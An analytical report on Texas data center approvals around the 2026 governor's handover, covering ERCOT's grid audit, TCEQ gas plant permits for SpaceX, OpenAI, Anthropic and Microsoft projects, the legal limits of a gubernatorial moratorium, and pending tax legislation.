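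Developers can keep building while they wait. Core Scientific has started construction at its Hunt site, where it plans to use 431 MW, although the project has only a provisional classification. A developer with enough money can finish its buildings, but it risks having no power for them if ERCOT later removes the project from Batch Zero.

ERCOT's reports on the eligibility check and the community impact survey are due on 10 December, and the PUC plans to discuss them on 17 December. Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026) described the audit as necessary before connections could resume. ERCOT has not made clear whether it will start approving connections when it files the reports or after the commissioners discuss them. Abbott's August letter requires a completed audit but does not specify who decides when it is complete.

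Some of the 17 projects that lack only permission to energize might switch on before Hinojosa takes office, if they pass the eligibility check and ERCOT lifts the pause in December.

Other projects will wait longer because ERCOT expects to miss its April 2027 deadline for the joint study. The exceptions listed in ERCOT's *PUC Approval of Good Cause Exceptions Relating To Batch Zero Process* (2026) do not cover that deadline, so ERCOT will need another exception from the PUC or a change to its rules. Julien Dumoulin-Smith, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, warned in August that the 2027 legislative session "could delay things further", according to Utility Dive.

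The delay also affects planning for the whole grid. ERCOT wants to confirm which projects are base loads before it publishes its long-term demand forecast, because unverified requests would make the forecast less accurate. It uses that forecast to assess the grid's reliability, and it warned that the delay could also hold up its December report on whether Texas will have enough generating capacity. Until ERCOT finishes the sorting, officials will have to plan power lines and judge the risk of shortages using outdated estimates of demand.

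### The proposed connection contract

The PUC continued to work on permanent rules during the grid pause. On 5 November, the day ERCOT gave its survey update, the commission's staff asked for comments on a standard contract for large customers connecting to the ERCOT grid. The contract would put parts of Senate Bill 6 into practice and would apply to factories as well as data centers.

According to the National Law Review, a customer would have to:

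- pay the full cost of the facilities that connect its site, plus nonrefundable contributions toward the transmission equipment needed for the connection
- pay a minimum bill based on the peak demand in its contract
- disclose information that includes its water and energy use
- let ERCOT and the PUC's staff audit and verify what it reports

ERCOT could also give a customer's transmission capacity to someone else in certain circumstances.

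The minimum bill could discourage developers from reserving far more power than they need. A company that contracts for a gigawatt and uses half of it would still pay a bill based on the full gigawatt. The size of the effect will depend on how the PUC calculates the minimum.

The disclosure rules resemble parts of Abbott's audit but would last longer. His survey was a single request, while the contract would require customers to agree to provide water and energy data as a condition of connection. Data centers that generate all their own power would not need the contract, so information about off-grid campuses would still be lacking.

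The PUC's staff also asked whether the contract should prohibit a customer from assigning it to another company. A ban would hinder speculators who reserve grid capacity in the hope of selling the project, but it could also hinder serious developers, who sometimes transfer a project to a lender or a new owner before it is finished. Comments and requests for a public hearing are due on 14 December, three days before the commissioners discuss ERCOT's audit.

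## The permits issued since, and those still sought before 19 January

### SpaceX's gas turbines near Brownsville

The first air permit after the restart appears to have gone to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which bought his AI company xAI in February 2026. SpaceX is building a data center near the Port of Brownsville, close to the Mexican border, and TCEQ approved a gas plant for it on 16 November. The company expects to spend $24 billion on the first phase, according to *Texas county blocks tax break for SpaceX data center* (Edwards, 2026).

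SpaceX had registered the plant with TCEQ on 8 September, nearly two weeks before Abbott ordered the permit pause. The 956 Report's *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026) describes the filing. SpaceX plans to start with 35 temporary turbines of four models, totaling about 748 MW. Eight larger turbines totaling 708 MW will replace them, but the filing gives no date.

SpaceX used TCEQ's standard permit for generating units, paid a $900 fee and did not have to notify its neighbors. The filing did not mention a data center, though it listed an industry code for data processing. When The 956 Report published the documents on 3 November, the company had not said publicly what the plant would power. Eight days later, *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center on land Brownsville removed* (Ardary, 2026) reported the company's plan.

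TCEQ's permit lets SpaceX's temporary turbines emit 248.86 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克想把AI送上太空，却先在地球上打起了环保“算盘”* (2026), a Chinese news report. These gases help form smog. The limit is 1.14 tons below the 250-ton threshold at which the plant would have needed a federal permit. Companies can legally accept a limit just under the threshold to avoid federal review, but they must then stay under that limit. These turbines would exceed it if they ran slightly longer or dirtier than SpaceX's consultants assumed.

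TCEQ's 45-day target for SpaceX's standard permit would have fallen on 23 October, so the permit pause probably delayed SpaceX by a little over three weeks.

SpaceX may not have lost even that much time. Cleanview analyzed satellite images and found that the company had begun installing the temporary turbines before it had the permit. Cleanview did not give a start date, which could matter legally. If the work began on or after 23 October, SpaceX might argue that it was free to start because TCEQ's 45 days to object had passed, although TCEQ was holding back authorizations for data centers at the time. An earlier start would be harder to defend.

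Opponents in Cameron County have protested that this data center and others in the Rio Grande Valley will "use up water" and raise energy bills, FOX 7 Austin reported. The complaint about bills is weaker here than elsewhere because the gas plant will supply the data center without relying on the state grid, according to Info7's *Texas frena beneficios fiscales para proyecto de SpaceX*. Residents also worry about air pollution, and the standard permit gave them no formal way to object. In July, The Texas Tribune's *Planned Texas data centers could emit significant pollution* (2026) had reported that regulators were letting data centers start up hundreds of new pollution sources with no public notice or environmental review.

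It is also unclear whether SpaceX met the conditions that Abbott set in September. The television station ABC13 asked whether the newly approved permits, including one for a Starbase site, met those conditions. The station had not received an answer by the Thursday after the restart, according to HeadTopics' *TCEQ resumes data center permits before ordered review is completed*. ERCOT's survey may not have helped TCEQ much with other projects either. In the preliminary results, respondents for 63 percent of medium-sized projects could not say whether the projects would generate all their own power, and respondents for 70 percent could not answer questions about the projects' effect on the community.

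### The county's refusal of a tax break

SpaceX's case to local officials rested mainly on jobs and investment. It asked Cameron County to exempt the project from all property tax for ten years in exchange for fixed annual payments. The company promised 500 permanent jobs and warned that without the exemption it would move part of its investment outside the county, according to ABC Color's *Texas dice no a las exenciones fiscales que pide Elon Musk* (2026).

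On 17 November, the day after TCEQ issued the permit, county commissioners voted 3–2 against taking the exemption request any further. Joey Lopez, who voted to continue, said the county should have looked at the final figures before deciding. David Garza, who voted no, said the exemption would have cost taxpayers $48 million per job. He said his vote had nothing to do with the election or with opposition to data centers.

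Garza's figure is much too high. He divided the $24 billion investment by 500 jobs, but an exemption costs the county only the tax on a property, not its full value. SpaceX estimated that the site would have a taxable value of $13.8 billion in its first year. At an illustrative tax rate of 1 percent, and if the property kept its full value, ten years without tax would cost the county about $2.8 million per job. The payments that SpaceX offered would reduce that, but it would still be a lot of public money for each job, which supports his argument.

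The vote did not stop the project, and SpaceX has also asked Starbase, the city it founded around its launch site, for a tax break. Starbase's commissioners will hold a hearing on 9 December, according to N+'s *Aprueban Centro de Datos de SpaceX en Texas*. Brownsville removed the site from its city limits earlier this year at SpaceX's request, and Starbase then annexed it. As part of the deal, SpaceX offered about $220 million for Brownsville's water and sewer systems. Texas cities have more power over land use than counties do, so the move gave SpaceX's company town more say over the site than any other local government.

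### SpaceX's second application, for fuel cells

On 13 November, the day Abbott's staff ended the permit pause, SpaceX applied to TCEQ for a second and much larger power plant at Starbase. It would consist of about 4.3 GW of Bloom Energy fuel cells, according to Bloomberg's report on the filing, which Hindustan Times carried as *Musk's SpaceX to use Bloom Energy Systems*. The fuel cells produce electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. SpaceX wants the power to train an AI model for Starmind, its planned network of data centers in orbit.

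Fuel cells pollute much less than turbines for the same output, but more than 13,000 of them would still produce substantial emissions. IT之家's *SpaceX 得州 Starmind 数据中心靠燃料电池供电，排污认定卡监管红线*, another Chinese report, gives estimates for them and for eight gas turbines that would remain at the site:

| Pollutant | Fuel cells, tons a year | Eight turbines, tons a year | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 57 | 244 | 301 |
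| Volatile organic compounds | 188 | 89 | 277 |
| Carbon monoxide | 245 | 156 | 401 |

Each plant stays below 250 tons for all three pollutants listed, but their combined emissions exceed that amount for each pollutant. It therefore matters a great deal whether TCEQ treats the plants as one source of pollution or two.

SpaceX argues that the plants are economically independent and that TCEQ should review them separately. Under federal rules, regulators can combine sources that have the same owner, belong to the same industrial category and stand on adjoining land. SpaceX owns both plants, which would be side by side. It also registered the turbines under a data-processing code, which makes it harder to argue that they belong to a different industry from fuel cells that power AI training.

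Sources disagree about the turbines in the table. SpaceX's September filing describes eight new turbines that would replace all 35 temporary units, while TechCrunch reported that eight of the original 35 would stay, as 凤凰网 pointed out. The combined totals could therefore change.

TCEQ's decision on how to count the emissions may also determine whether it rules on the permit before or after Hinojosa takes office. If the fuel cells qualify for a standard permit, the agency's 45-day target for a ruling would fall on 28 December. Full federal review has a target of 365 days, which would put the decision well into Hinojosa's term. TCEQ had not ruled on the application by the start of December, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Plans 4.3GW Texas AI Data Centre Powered by Bloom Fuel Cells*.

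Even with a permit, SpaceX would probably have to wait for most of the equipment. Bloom says it can deliver power in as little as 90 days, but it expects to have the capacity to make only 4 to 5 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2027, about twice what it has now. At the current rate, Bloom would need roughly two years to supply SpaceX's plant, and Oracle also wants up to 2.45 GW for a data center in New Mexico.

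### How much capacity TCEQ has approved

TCEQ issued two other air permits soon after the restart, according to Jagran's *नई गवर्नर के सख्त नियमों से पहले SpaceX का बड़ा कदम*, an Indian news report. One is for a plant that will power the CloudBurst data center near San Marcos, and the other is for an Atlas Energy Solutions plant northeast of Abilene.

Cleanview counted 2.9 GW of approvals in the first few days. If that total covers the same three permits, the CloudBurst and Atlas plants account for a little over 2 GW of it. Cleanview later raised its count for the first week to about 5 GW.

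By 18 November, Cleanview had counted 24 GW of on-site gas plants for data centers with permits, including the first 2.9 GW approved after the restart. That is equal to more than a quarter of the gas capacity now operating in Texas, which is about 84 GW. Only about 3 GW of the 24 GW is operating or under construction.

Cleanview sells data on power projects. Its totals depend on its staff's judgment about which gas plants will serve data centers, and they are hard to check against state records. TCEQ (2026) lists the applicant, facility, permit number and date received for each pending air permit, but not the plant's capacity or customer, so anyone checking Cleanview's count has to open the applications one at a time. The list can also be out of date; a copy from 13 October used data from 28 August.

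Individual permits account for about 15 GW of the 24 GW. Pacifico Energy's GW Ranch makes up 7.65 GW, and Inside Climate News' *Developer Calls GW Ranch in Pecos County, Texas, the ‘Largest Power Project’* described its air pollution permit as the country's largest. Project Matador, near Amarillo, has approval for more than 5.1 GW, according to Sierra Club's *Texas Environmental Agency Greenlights Nation's Largest Proposed Fossil Fuel Power Plant Complex* (2026). The rest of the 15 GW comes from SpaceX's turbines and three smaller plants near San Antonio, in Shackelford County and in Hubbard. The remaining 9 GW of the 24 would have to come from other projects, which seems plausible given how many Texas developers have applied.

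GW Ranch and Project Matador account for more than half of the permitted capacity, and according to Kern, neither has a customer yet. A developer can get an air permit long before it has a tenant, a loan or any turbines. The 24 GW is therefore a poor guide to how much Texas will build, though it shows how much developers could try to build without another air permit.

### The forecast for January

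Cleanview also found 38 pending applications for on-site gas plants. It predicted that TCEQ could approve another 6 to 10 GW before Hinojosa takes office on 19 January, which would bring the total to between 30 and 34 GW.

Cleanview based its forecast on how far each application had progressed and how long TCEQ had taken with earlier ones. Cleanview did not publish a date or probability for each of the 38 applications, so outsiders can't reproduce the range.

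TCEQ's record makes fast approvals plausible. Many gas plants of up to 500 MW for data centers have received permits within a month, according to Route Fifty's *In the West Texas oil patch, companies plan gas power plants* (2026). Misae Gas Power's 519 MW plant outside San Antonio received its permit in 22 days.

The low end of the forecast, 6 GW, depends heavily on two large projects, one for OpenAI in Shackelford County and one for Microsoft near Pecos. Together they would add about 4.6 GW, roughly three-quarters of that total. This figure excludes capacity already permitted for OpenAI's campus, because the new permit would replace a smaller one. If TCEQ approved both projects, a few smaller plants would be enough to reach 6 GW. Without the Microsoft project, TCEQ would need to approve several more of the others in less than nine weeks.

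### Three campuses that need more power than they have permits for

Each of these projects has a well-known AI company as its customer. The figures show where they stood on 18 November, two days after permitting resumed:

| Project | Customer | Permitted | Needed or contracted | Still sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vantage campus, Shackelford County | OpenAI | 709 MW | More than 1.4 GW | 2.6 GW, replacing the first permit |
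| Nexus Hubbard, south of Dallas | Anthropic | About 490 MW | 1.6 GW | Up to 5.2 GW |
| Chevron's Kilby plant, Reeves County | Microsoft | None | 2.67 GW | Permit for the whole plant |

**Vantage and OpenAI.** Vantage Data Centers is constructing all ten buildings of its campus at once. Its power supplier, VoltaGrid, received a permit last summer for 210 gas engines, which can supply less than half the electricity the campus needs. VoltaGrid then applied to install 620 engines with a capacity of 2.6 GW. The new permit would replace the old one, raising the company's permitted capacity by about 1.9 GW.

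TCEQ seems to have issued that permit within days. Cleanview's later article is headlined *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. The capacity figures are also consistent with this. Adding 2.6 GW to the 2.9 GW already approved and subtracting the 709 MW permit gives 4.8 GW, close to the 5 GW that Cleanview reported for the first week. If TCEQ did issue the permit, OpenAI's campus no longer depends on what Hinojosa does about new air permits.

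**Nexus and Anthropic.** Nexus Data Centers is in a much weaker position. It told regulators that its plant would not connect to any utility, so its Hubbard campus will have to generate all its own power. Anthropic has signed four leases there, and Google has guaranteed Anthropic's rent and power payments, which helped Nexus raise a $15 billion loan. In exchange for the guarantee, Google would get about 20 percent of the project.

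In June 2025 Nexus received a permit for 24 engines with a capacity of about 490 MW, or 31 percent of the 1.6 GW that Anthropic signed up for. The campus still needs permits for about 1.1 GW, and probably more, because a site with no grid connection needs spare generators for breakdowns and maintenance.

Nexus has applied to install up to 5.2 GW of gas turbines, more than three times what Anthropic has contracted for. TCEQ gave preliminary approval in September, but someone requested a hearing in October. Cleanview sees no way for TCEQ to issue the permit before Abbott leaves office. Construction is well underway, so Nexus and its lenders are taking the risk that a new administration will delay most of the campus's power.

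Chevron has no air permit for its Kilby plant. In June it agreed to sell Microsoft 2.67 GW of the plant's power for 20 years. Chevron plans to start supplying electricity in 2028 and to make its final investment decision by the end of December, Kern reported.

TCEQ's three commissioners will consider the application at their 16 December meeting. Newsroom America's *TCEQ to Weigh Guadalupe River Permit Settlement, New Power Plant* (2026) summarizes the agenda, which lists the applicant as Energy Forge One. TCEQ's *2026-06-10* (2026), a notice for a public meeting held that day, calls the project the Kilby Power Plant. Energy Forge One is seeking a state air permit and two federal ones, including one for greenhouse gases, so its application has gone through a much fuller review than SpaceX's turbines did.

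Kilby is the largest project with a known decision date before the handover. If the commissioners approve its permit, Chevron will have about two weeks before its own deadline to decide on the investment. If they postpone the decision by more than a month, Hinojosa will be governor when they return to it.

### Whether companies are rushing

Many reports described a race to get permits before January. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported that data center builders were rushing to get approvals before Hinojosa arrived. The claim changed as other outlets repeated it. BigGo Finance's *Texas Races to Unfreeze 1,800 Data Center Projects as Developers Rush Permits* (2026) described developers as rushing to submit applications rather than to get approvals.

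A company can want a quick decision on an application it filed months ago, and that would be true under any governor. A wave of new applications after 3 November would be much better evidence that the election had changed what companies were doing. The filings with known dates are mostly old ones:

| Application | In TCEQ's hands by | Filed after the election? | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
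| Chevron's Kilby plant | 10 June | No | Vote on 16 December |
| SpaceX's turbines | 8 September | No | Approved 16 November |
| VoltaGrid's 2.6 GW plant for OpenAI | Before the permit pause | No | Apparently approved |
| Nexus's second plant | Before the permit pause | No | Pending |
| SpaceX's fuel cells | 13 November | Yes | Pending |

TCEQ had received four of these five applications before Abbott ordered the permit pause, when polls still had him ahead. Their progress since November shows that TCEQ is working through a backlog, not that the companies applied because they feared Hinojosa.

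SpaceX's application for more than 13,000 fuel cells is the one clear example of a new filing. The company applied ten days after the election, but it must have started preparing an application that large well before Abbott's staff lifted the pause that day. It may have hurried to finish, or the date may be a coincidence.

The evidence that companies are in a hurry to build is better. SpaceX installed turbines before it had a permit, Vantage is putting up ten buildings at once, and Nexus is building a campus with less than a third of the power permits it needs. Thomas (2026), in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*, described SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic as "racing" to permit and build before new regulations take effect. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's projects were moving quickly long before the election. AI companies want computing power as soon as they can get it, and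 that alone could explain most of the haste.

Some critics accuse the regulator, rather than the companies, of rushing. Public Citizen titled its statement on the restart *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (Public Citizen, 2026), and Sam Law of FracTracker Alliance told ABC13 that TCEQ was doing a "bum rush" of permits. The number of approvals in the first week is weak evidence for this, because any agency that keeps reviewing applications during an eight-week pause in issuing permits will have some ready when it resumes.

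TCEQ has issued quick approvals before. In 2025 it approved a 900 MW gas plant in Wharton, south of Houston, 24 hours after the developer applied, according to DeSmog's *In Texas, AI Gold Rush Helps Spur Demand* (2025). The Environmental Integrity Project argued that the plant was too large for the standard permit it received and that the state was "essentially rubber stamping" some applications. Abbott was not about to leave office then, so TCEQ's speed now may just be its usual practice.

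VoltaGrid's permit is the best evidence that TCEQ has sped up. If TCEQ did approve it in the first week after the restart, the permit came more than three weeks before the agency's original estimate of 15 December, despite the pause. But that estimate may have been cautious, and one permit can't show that TCEQ is treating other applications the same way.

Companies could also leave Texas. John Carrington, chief executive of ERock, which sells generators for on-site power, said that Arkansas, Oklahoma and West Virginia were ready to take projects if Texas tightened its rules, Jagran reported. His business gives him an interest in warning against stricter rules. A developer with land, a gas supply and a half-built campus in Texas would find it expensive to move, and is more likely to press for a permit before January.

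Companies that have not yet applied have little time left. The target for a full case-by-case review is 285 days, but the inauguration is only 77 days after the election. A new gas plant could realistically get approval in that time only with a lighter authorization or exceptionally fast treatment. A developer would have to apply by 5 December to get a standard permit by 19 January on TCEQ's normal 45-day schedule. TCEQ records the date it receives each application, so comparing the number of filings between the election and 5 December with earlier months would show whether developers rushed to apply.

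## What Hinojosa can and cannot stop after she takes office

### What she has said since the election

Since she won, Hinojosa has repeated her promise of a moratorium but said more about its limits. On 5 November she told CNN that "we need to stop what we are doing with data centers" until the state has laws to protect Texans, according to The Korea Times' *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens* (2026). In the same interview, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Texas Governor-Elect Wants Data Center Pause; White House Says ‘Communities’ Should Decide* (2026), she said she wanted communities to help decide "if and how" data centers arrive, and that they had to be able to walk away from a negotiation to get what they need.

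In the same interview, Hinojosa said Texas had always been a pro-business state, but under her the relationship would have to be a partnership that benefits Texans. "It is not that I hate data centers," she added. She also said Texas could have a strong working relationship with Elon Musk and his companies on her administration's terms. That day she asked the head of the state parks agency to take no action during the transition on a reported plan to sell Boca Chica State Park to SpaceX. The request is not binding, because she has no formal power before 19 January.

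In a later Fox News interview, Hinojosa said she did not think she could stop projects that already had approval, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. Zeitlin reported in *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* that the SpaceX investor Gavin Baker found her policies reasonable, citing an interview in which she said the moratorium would apply to new permits, not to projects already permitted.

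A ban on new approvals would still be broad. Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026) interpreted her October promise as covering both environmental permits and grid connections. But many existing projects still need approvals. Anthropic's campus in Hubbard, for example, needs a second air permit, 17 data centers lack only permission to energize, and a developer with an air permit may still need stormwater coverage. Her reported statements do not make clear whether she would treat these as new approvals.

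It is also unclear how long the moratorium would last. *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* (Foxhall, 2026) described it as lasting until the Legislature meets in January to pass protections. But lawmakers convene on 12 January, a week before Hinojosa takes office, so a moratorium that ended then would expire before she could impose it. Her October version, which would last until they pass new laws, makes more sense. The regular session ends on 31 May, 132 days after her inauguration. If she waited for the new laws to take effect, which for most bills means 1 September, the moratorium would last more than seven months, compared with 53 days for Abbott's permit pause.

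### How far a governor's letter binds an agency

Hinojosa would now have to start a new permit pause at TCEQ, because Abbott's staff ended the existing one. Many people expect the moratorium to be the easiest of her promises to keep. John Hall, who heads the Houston Advanced Research Center, said that extending Abbott's pause was largely within her authority, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026). His comment appeared the day before the pause ended.

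The legal basis for doing that by letter is weak. The best authority is *In re Greg Abbott*, a 2022 Supreme Court of Texas decision about another of Abbott's letters. Abbott had told the state's child welfare agency to follow an attorney general's opinion that certain medical treatments for transgender children could count as child abuse. The agency announced it would comply with his "directive". A doctor and the parents of a transgender child then sued Abbott, the agency and its commissioner.

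The court unanimously held that the letter did not bind the agency. The Texas Constitution divides executive power among several elected officials, while the federal constitution gives it to one president. The Legislature also creates the state's agencies and rarely gives the governor control over their decisions by law. Abbott cited no law authorizing him to bind the agency, and the court knew of none. He could state his views and try to influence the agency, but it alone was legally responsible for what it did.

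The same reasoning seems to apply to TCEQ. State law gives the agency the power to issue air permits, and Abbott's August letter on grid connections also cited no law that lets a governor halt approvals. His pauses took effect because the agencies went along with them. Sandra Haverlah, president of the Texas Consumer Association, told Texas Public Radio that they complied with his audit partly because he had appointed their leaders. Hinojosa will send her first letters to the same leaders, none of whom she appointed.

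Hinojosa made a similar argument against Abbott in August. "Guidelines from the governor aren't laws," she said in her campaign's *STATEMENT* (2026), and she asked what would happen when companies did not comply. The same question applies to a moratorium that she orders by letter.

The court noted that some of a governor's orders are binding because a statute supports them. The main such statute is the Texas Disaster Act, which gives a governor's orders the force of law during a declared disaster. The act's definition of a disaster includes drought and energy emergencies, so Hinojosa could try to use it. According to the Hinojosa campaign's *NEW* (2026), she asked Abbott for an emergency executive order in July and said "he has the power to do it today", so she may have had something like this in mind.

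A disaster declaration lasts only 30 days unless the governor renews it, and the Legislature can end it. Developers would argue that a planned building is not a disaster. Hinojosa would have a better case for limiting new water or power use in a place with a severe shortage than for stopping every data center permit in the state.

### Whether a pause would survive a lawsuit

The most likely challenger is a company whose permit TCEQ is holding back even though its application is complete. The law requires TCEQ to grant a qualifying air permit within a reasonable time, and the Texas Water Code lets an applicant ask a court to make the agency explain why it should not act immediately. After the 2022 decision, TCEQ would need its own reason for the delay, such as missing information about emissions, because an instruction from the governor would not be enough.

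What counts as a reasonable time depends on the permit. TCEQ aims to complete a full case-by-case review in 285 days and a standard permit in 45. A seven-month moratorium might seem reasonable for a complicated application that arrived in January, but it would be hard to defend for a plant that was ready for approval when she took office.

A developer could also object to how the agency adopted the pause. In the 2022 case, the plaintiffs argued that the child welfare agency's announcement was in effect a new rule, and that state law required the agency to take public comment before adopting it. The court did not decide that question. A developer could make the same argument if TCEQ announced that it was halting a whole class of permits.

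Even a weak pause could last for a while, because a Texas agency automatically suspends a temporary injunction by appealing it. In the 2022 case, an appeals court restored the injunction, but the Supreme Court limited it to the people who had sued. The Supreme Court ruled on 13 May, and the letter at issue dated from 22 February. A developer might therefore win its own permit while TCEQ continued to hold back everyone else's.

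I expect a pause by letter would not stop a determined applicant with a finished application, but it might still delay many others through the spring session.

Companies also have reasons not to sue TCEQ, since they will need permits, inspections and renewals from it for years. If they did sue, TCEQ would have to be willing to defend the pause. The attorney general, soon to be the Democrat Nathan Johnson, would represent the agency in court.

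The grid pause may be easier to defend. The PUC has broad authority over ERCOT, and in August it formally excused ERCOT from its Batch Zero deadlines. A developer challenging that delay would have to contest a commission decision. But the PUC's exceptions covered deadlines for studies and classifications, so the hold on energizing finished projects has less legal support.

### Chairs and commissioners

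Hinojosa could avoid some of these problems if the agencies agreed with her. *Democrats' Victory in Texas Raises Potential for Environmental Reform* (Martin and Baddour, 2026) notes that the incoming leaders can appoint new environmental regulators. But they cannot do so quickly.

From her first day, Hinojosa can replace the chairs of TCEQ and the PUC at will, but state law limits her choice to sitting members, all of whom Abbott appointed. A new chair could influence the agenda and ask staff harder questions, but would still have only one of three votes at TCEQ or one of five at the PUC. TCEQ's commissioners, not the governor, choose the agency's executive director, who issues most uncontested permits.

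Hinojosa cannot dismiss Abbott's appointees. Under the Texas Constitution, governors may remove only their own appointees, and only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Scripps News reported in November that Public Citizen had called for TCEQ's commissioners to resign. Because she cannot remove them, their resignations would help her a great deal.

Otherwise she has to wait for their six-year terms to end. One TCEQ term ends on 31 August of each odd-numbered year, and PUC terms end on 1 September of odd-numbered years. Texas Public Radio reported that her first TCEQ appointment could come as early as January or as late as September 2027. A January appointment would probably require a resignation or an appointee whom the Senate had not yet confirmed. If no commissioners left early, she would not have appointed a majority of either commission until 2029, more than halfway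 through her term.

Her appointees also need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and Republicans control the Senate. Someone she appoints while the Senate is not meeting can start work immediately, but the Senate can reject that person later. She will probably need to choose commissioners whom at least some Republicans can accept.

### Permits that developers already hold

A permit that TCEQ has issued is much safer from a new governor than a pending application. Under the Texas Water Code, the agency can revoke or suspend a permit only on specific grounds, such as violating its terms, polluting beyond legal limits or misleading the agency to obtain it. The holder is entitled to notice and a hearing first, and can then challenge the decision in court. TCEQ reviews a case-by-case air permit for renewal only after ten years, so permits issued this winter would come up in 2036 or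 2037.

TCEQ suspended at least 17 construction approvals in October, but its online system had granted those automatically. The agency's engineers review an air permit before it is issued, so TCEQ would find it harder to justify suspending one that its own staff had recommended.

Michael Webber, an energy expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told Texas Public Radio that everything now under development and construction would continue, because it is "really hard and expensive to stop projects that are partway through". Nancy Sims, a political scientist at the University of Houston, also thought a moratorium could affect only new data centers, according to La Nación's *Antes de que asuma Hinojosa*. Webber's claim seems too broad for projects under development that still need permits. It is better supported for those under construction, whose owners have spent much of the money and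 already hold at least some approvals.

The Houston Chronicle, quoted by Off the Kuff, found construction continuing at six sites during Abbott's pause and suggested that Hinojosa could have the same problem if she tried a similar tactic. To enforce a pause, TCEQ would have to inspect sites and penalize builders, and a letter from the governor does not give it more inspectors.

Enforcement is Hinojosa's best option against a project already under way. If a company builds without a permit or exceeds its emission limits, the state can act under existing law, without a moratorium. Off the Kuff suggests that Johnson may step in as attorney general where compliance is in doubt. The blog also recommends that Hinojosa demand a public account of existing projects and their status. She could ask for that on her first day, and it would make violations easier to find.

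How much a moratorium could affect depends on which projects it covers. Modo Energy, a research firm, counts about 25 GW of Texas data center projects under construction and another 4.6 GW with permits, Zeitlin reported. Projects totaling a further 90 GW have only been announced or have submitted nothing beyond grid studies. Brandt Vermillion of Modo said that targeting projects under construction would change the outlook "a ton". If Hinojosa stopped only projects without permits, he thought investors should worry more about shortages of equipment such as chips.

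GLJ Research estimated that her win put about 13 GW of projects at immediate risk, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Democratic victories put billions in AI data center projects at risk*. That is far below Modo's 90 GW, presumably because many announced projects would not have needed a decision soon. Analysts at Jefferies were less concerned, expecting her victory to raise costs and requirements more than it restricted the number of projects, according to The Daily Upside's *The Lone Star State of Data Centers After Historic Texas Midterms*.

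### A gas plant permitted in December

Suppose TCEQ issues a case-by-case air permit on 16 December 2026 for a gas plant that will supply a data center off the grid. The developer has land but has not ordered turbines or started work. TCEQ's rules give the developer 18 months to begin construction, and the agency can extend the deadline by up to 18 months.

| Date | What happens | Effect on the plant |
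|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2026 | TCEQ issues the air permit | The developer may build the plant |
| 19 January 2027 | Hinojosa takes office | The permit stays valid, but a moratorium could hold up other approvals |
| 1 September 2027 | Most new state laws take effect | The plant or its customer may face new requirements |
| 16 June 2028 | The 18 months end | TCEQ can void the permit if construction has not begun and it has granted no extension |
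| 16 December 2029 | A full extension ends | The developer may need a new permit |

The plant would be most vulnerable in January over its construction permit, because TCEQ could withhold stormwater coverage if the developer had not yet filed for it, even though the air permit was valid. A careful developer would file before the inauguration. It could also sign construction contracts, because federal rules can treat a project as started once its owner has commitments it cannot cancel without a substantial loss.

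The developer would need to start or obtain an extension by June 2028, when Hinojosa might have appointed only one of TCEQ's three commissioners. By December 2029 she could have appointed two, and the developer would be in a much weaker position if it still had not started. A long delay is plausible because manufacturers are quoting delivery dates in the 2030s for heavy turbines.

These deadlines matter for the roughly 21 GW of on-site gas plants that have permits but are not yet under construction, according to the figures Thomas reported. Hinojosa probably cannot cancel those permits, but some may expire during her term if the plants' owners can't find customers, money or equipment.

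### What the Legislature could pass, and when

New laws would give her a much stronger legal basis than letters. The Legislature meets in regular session for 140 days every two years. Under the state constitution, a new law cannot take effect until 90 days after the session ends unless two-thirds of all members in each chamber (21 of 31 senators and 100 of 150 representatives) vote for an earlier date.

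The constitution also stops the chambers from passing most bills in the first 60 days of a session. The governor can lift that restriction for subjects she declares emergencies. If Hinojosa declared data centers an emergency on her first day, lawmakers could vote on bills about them well before mid-March, which would shorten the moratorium and make it easier to defend.

Democrats will control the House for the first time since 2003, but Republicans kept the Senate. The new lieutenant governor, who presides over the Senate, is a Democrat who backed a moratorium during the campaign. But the Republican majority sets the Senate's rules, and no bill can pass without Republican votes.

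Repealing the sales tax exemption already has enough support to pass the Senate. The National Law Review's *Texas Lawmakers File to Repeal the Data Center Sales Tax Exemption* reported that lawmakers filed at least five repeal bills on 9 November, the first day they could. By that evening, 23 senators had signed Senate Bill 293, by Republican Joan Huffman, chair of the Senate Finance Committee. If all 23 voted for it, the bill would have two more votes than the Senate needs for the law to take effect early.

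| Proposal | Main sponsor | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 293 | Joan Huffman, Republican | End the sales tax exemption for everyone, including data centers that already have it |
| HB 167 | Trey Martinez Fischer, Democrat | End it for new projects and let existing exemptions run out |
| SB 338 | Charles Perry, Republican | Set rules on cooling, water reporting, the grid and local tax breaks |
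| Several bills | Judith Zaffirini, Democrat | Require a PUC permit before construction of sites of 75 MW or more, among other changes |

The main disagreement over the exemption concerns the 138 facilities that already have it, 59 of which received it in 2026. Some could make tax-free purchases for up to 20 more years. According to Huffman's announcement, quoted in FOX 26 Houston's *Texas State Senator Joan Huffman files legislation*, existing exemptions would end on the day her bill took effect. Both bills would also deny applications still pending on that day. Without the exemption, a company would pay the state rate of 6.25 percent, or $62.5 million in tax on every $1 billion of servers.

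Webber warned that reversing existing tax breaks could be unprecedented and possibly illegal. The Texas Constitution prohibits retroactive laws, and companies would say they had invested because of the exemption. SB 293 is easier to defend than Webber's warning suggests, because it would tax only future purchases. HB 167 would avoid most of the dispute but save the state less. The House may also decide which version advances, since the constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start there.

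Texans for Economic Liberty wants lawmakers to consider the economic benefits of data centers before they restrict the industry. The group commissioned a study from TXP, an economic consultancy in Austin, which estimated that data centers will generate $5.1 billion a year for Texas by 2028, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Study* (2026). They would make up almost 22 percent of the state's commercial and industrial tax base.

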